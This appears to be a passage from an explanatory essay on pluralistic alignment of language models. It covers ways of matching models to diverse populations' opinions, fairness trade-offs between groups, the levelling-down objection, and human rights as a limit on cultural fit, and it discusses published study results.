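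To test this, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA into short dialogues, with opinions in the proportions found in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. They trained a separate model for each country. This table shows the results for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the survey answers, which is 0 when the two match exactly:

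| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Example answers, then DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Example answers, then GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

Training on example answers brought the model fairly close to each country's spread of opinion, because log loss rewards matching how often each answer occurs. Further training with DPO undid much of that, while GDPO brought the model closer still.

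These distances measure only the belief the model chose before writing its answer. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the GDPO models' answers expressed that belief, so the opinions a user would read could be much further from the survey than the table suggests. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a separate model for each group and data with stated beliefs, which many preference datasets lack.

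### Three targets for a fair model

GDPO is based on the assumption that a model should express each opinion as often as people in a group do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this distributional pluralism and describes two alternatives. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever perspective the user or developer specifies.

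If someone asks whether adult children should live with their ageing parents, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain the main positions in one answer. A steerable model would answer as a Confucian or a Danish liberal might, if told to. A distributionally pluralistic model would say yes in about 70% of conversations if 70% of the chosen population would.

A model can't learn to present a range of views without examples of each, so targeted sampling can help by collecting those that are missing. Changing how much weight each group gets matters less, because a reasonable minority view belongs in the answer whether 5% or 40% of people hold it. Developers can also train a model directly to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model, without the separate community models that an earlier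 system needed. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving a fringe view the same space as a widely supported one can mislead people.

Both remedies suit steerable pluralism, the category in which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places most work on cultural alignment. Targeted sampling can supply the information the model needs about each perspective, and group DRO can keep it from learning some perspectives much less well than others. The groups don't have to share one answer because the prompt states the perspective, just as a clue about the user's group removed the conflict in the earlier yes-or-no example. However, the model may reduce a perspective to a stereotype, and many users never state their perspective.

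For distributional pluralism, the developer should sample people in proportion to the chosen population and train on average loss. Sorensen and colleagues expect that more data from a population will help a model match it. If A and B really make up 90% and 10% of the population, the model's original 75% yes is right under this target, and group DRO's 50% is wrong. However, a chatbot with users worldwide has no obvious population to match.

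Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training moves models away from this target. In all six comparisons, the post-trained model's answers to GlobalOpinionQA were further than the earlier version's from those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese people. Some of the distance between models and non-Western countries may therefore come from a loss of variety in the models' answers, which also separates them from Americans.

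### Equal people, equal groups or the worst-off

When one model can't suit everybody equally well, the developer has to decide how much each person's or group's gain should count. Suppose that group A has 90% of the users and group B has 10%, and a developer can choose among four models, which users have scored out of 100:

| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Average per person | Average per group | Lowest score |
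|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 84 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 78 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Model 1 is best if we count every person equally, model 2 if we count every group equally, and model 3 if we give absolute priority to the worst-off group.

Ordinary training minimises average loss over texts, so it does not give each person equal weight. People who publish little online have less influence than their share of the population would give them. Even a developer who cares only about the average user may therefore need targeted sampling to correct this imbalance.

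Giving each group equal weight keeps large cultures from outvoting small ones, but the result depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. India has more than 3,000 times as many people as Iceland, so if the two countries get equal weight, each Icelander counts more than 3,000 times as much as each Indian. Splitting India into its states would greatly reduce that imbalance, even though the people would be the same.

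Priority for the worst-off is often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing the rules of a society, without knowing their own place in it, would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited its least advantaged members. Group DRO similarly prioritises the group with the highest loss, but Rawls was writing about goods such as income and opportunities, not a model's loss. The group with the highest loss may be rich. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, one of the two countries that gained weight was probably Japan.

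Rawls's principle also doesn't require the worst-off to be a group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) criticises an earlier discussion of fairness for not explaining why the principle should apply to groups rather than individuals. Equalising a measure across groups could make the worst-off individuals worse off. The paper therefore treats comparisons between groups as a way to detect structural injustice, not as proof that a system is just.

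A developer can also choose something between an ordinary average and absolute priority. Sorensen and colleagues discuss a family of formulas that combine people's scores, u:

welfare = (mean of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0, the formula gives the average per person, and as α rises, low scores count for more. At α = 1, it becomes the geometric mean. At α = 2, model 1 gets 75.0, model 2 gets 77.4 and model 3 gets 64, so model 2 ranks first. Model 3 ranks first only when α exceeds about 36.7. Choosing model 3 over model 2 lowers nine people's scores by 16 points each and raises the tenth person's by four, which only an extreme aversion to inequality would justify in this example.

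### The levelling-down objection

Model 4 performs equally well for both groups, but worse for both than model 2. A developer who cared only about closing the gap would still choose model 4. Critics of equality call this levelling down, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) discusses it as a common argument against fairness measures that require equal results.

The objection is strong against a target of equal accuracy, which a developer could meet by making a model's English worse. It is weaker against DRO, under which model 2 ranks above model 4 because B's score is higher. But plain group DRO can still leave A worse off for no benefit, as in the two-group example, unless the developer uses excess loss.

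In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) challenges a principle that some people think the objection relies on, roughly that one outcome can't be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. If that principle is false, model 4 could be better than model 2 in one respect, equality, while still being worse overall. Egalitarians can therefore value equality without recommending model 4.

Another reply is that inequality can be bad for different reasons. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we can't decide where principles of equality apply until we have explained what makes inequality bad. If Hausa speakers get worse medical answers than English speakers, the main harm may be the bad answers, and making the English ones worse would help nobody. If a service makes Hausa speakers feel like second-class users, the gap itself may be part of the harm. The Stanford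 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds of complaint, calling the first non-comparative and the second comparative.

A developer can pursue equality while ruling out levelling down. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* suggests combining equality with a minimum level for each group. For a language model, the minimum could be each group's score before the remedy, so that no group loses. But this minimum would rule out many forms of targeted training, including fine-tuning Bielik for Americans, which made its answers worse for most Chinese personas.

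### Human rights as a limit on cultural fit

All these targets are based on the assumption that a closer match to people's values is good, but some widely held values harm other people. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said a man beating his wife can never be justified, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion would often not condemn wife-beating.

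Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia tested whether models further from WEIRD values conflict more often with human rights. They asked five models questions from the World Values Survey. Three language models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

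The second column of this table is a rank correlation between whether a country is Western and how closely the model's answers match those of its people. The others give the share of answers judged to violate each document:

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
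| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The researchers report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That fits their gaps with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, which are 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points. But GPT-3.5, the model that leaned furthest towards the West, was almost level with Qwen and did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4's low figures could also be due to its extensive post-training against harmful answers rather than to Western values. Five models are too few to separate these explanations.

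Some of the violations are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although it is a claim about what happens, not approval of it. Other violations are clearer, such as BLOOM and Llama-3 agreeing that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man".

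A universalist would say the study shows why cultural fit needs a limit. A woman in Tajikistan has the same rights to equality and safety as a woman in New Zealand, whatever most of her neighbours think. These rights are harder to dismiss as purely Western because governments in Asia, Africa and the Arab world have adopted regional charters that share principles such as dignity and equality. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under each of the four documents, so its lead doesn't depend on which one is used.

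The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is itself a contested standard. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. The African Charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the Southeast Asian and Arab charters put more emphasis on state sovereignty and local values. But governments wrote these regional charters, so they may not reflect what people in those regions believe either.

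Applying the documents to survey answers also involves judgement. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and disagreed on 12% of them. One disagreement was over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference. The AI judges matched the final human verdicts 91% of the time, but they got about 85% of the disputed cases wrong. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia accept that the line between a violation and a culturally specific view is often subjective.

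These doubts are much stronger for unwanted neighbours than for domestic violence. A developer could therefore use a short list of well-supported rights to limit the views a model endorses, and leave more contested questions to one of the three kinds of pluralism. This need not limit what the model reports. The model can accurately tell a user in Tajikistan that fewer than half of the people surveyed there said wife-beating is never justified, and still say that wife-beating is wrong.
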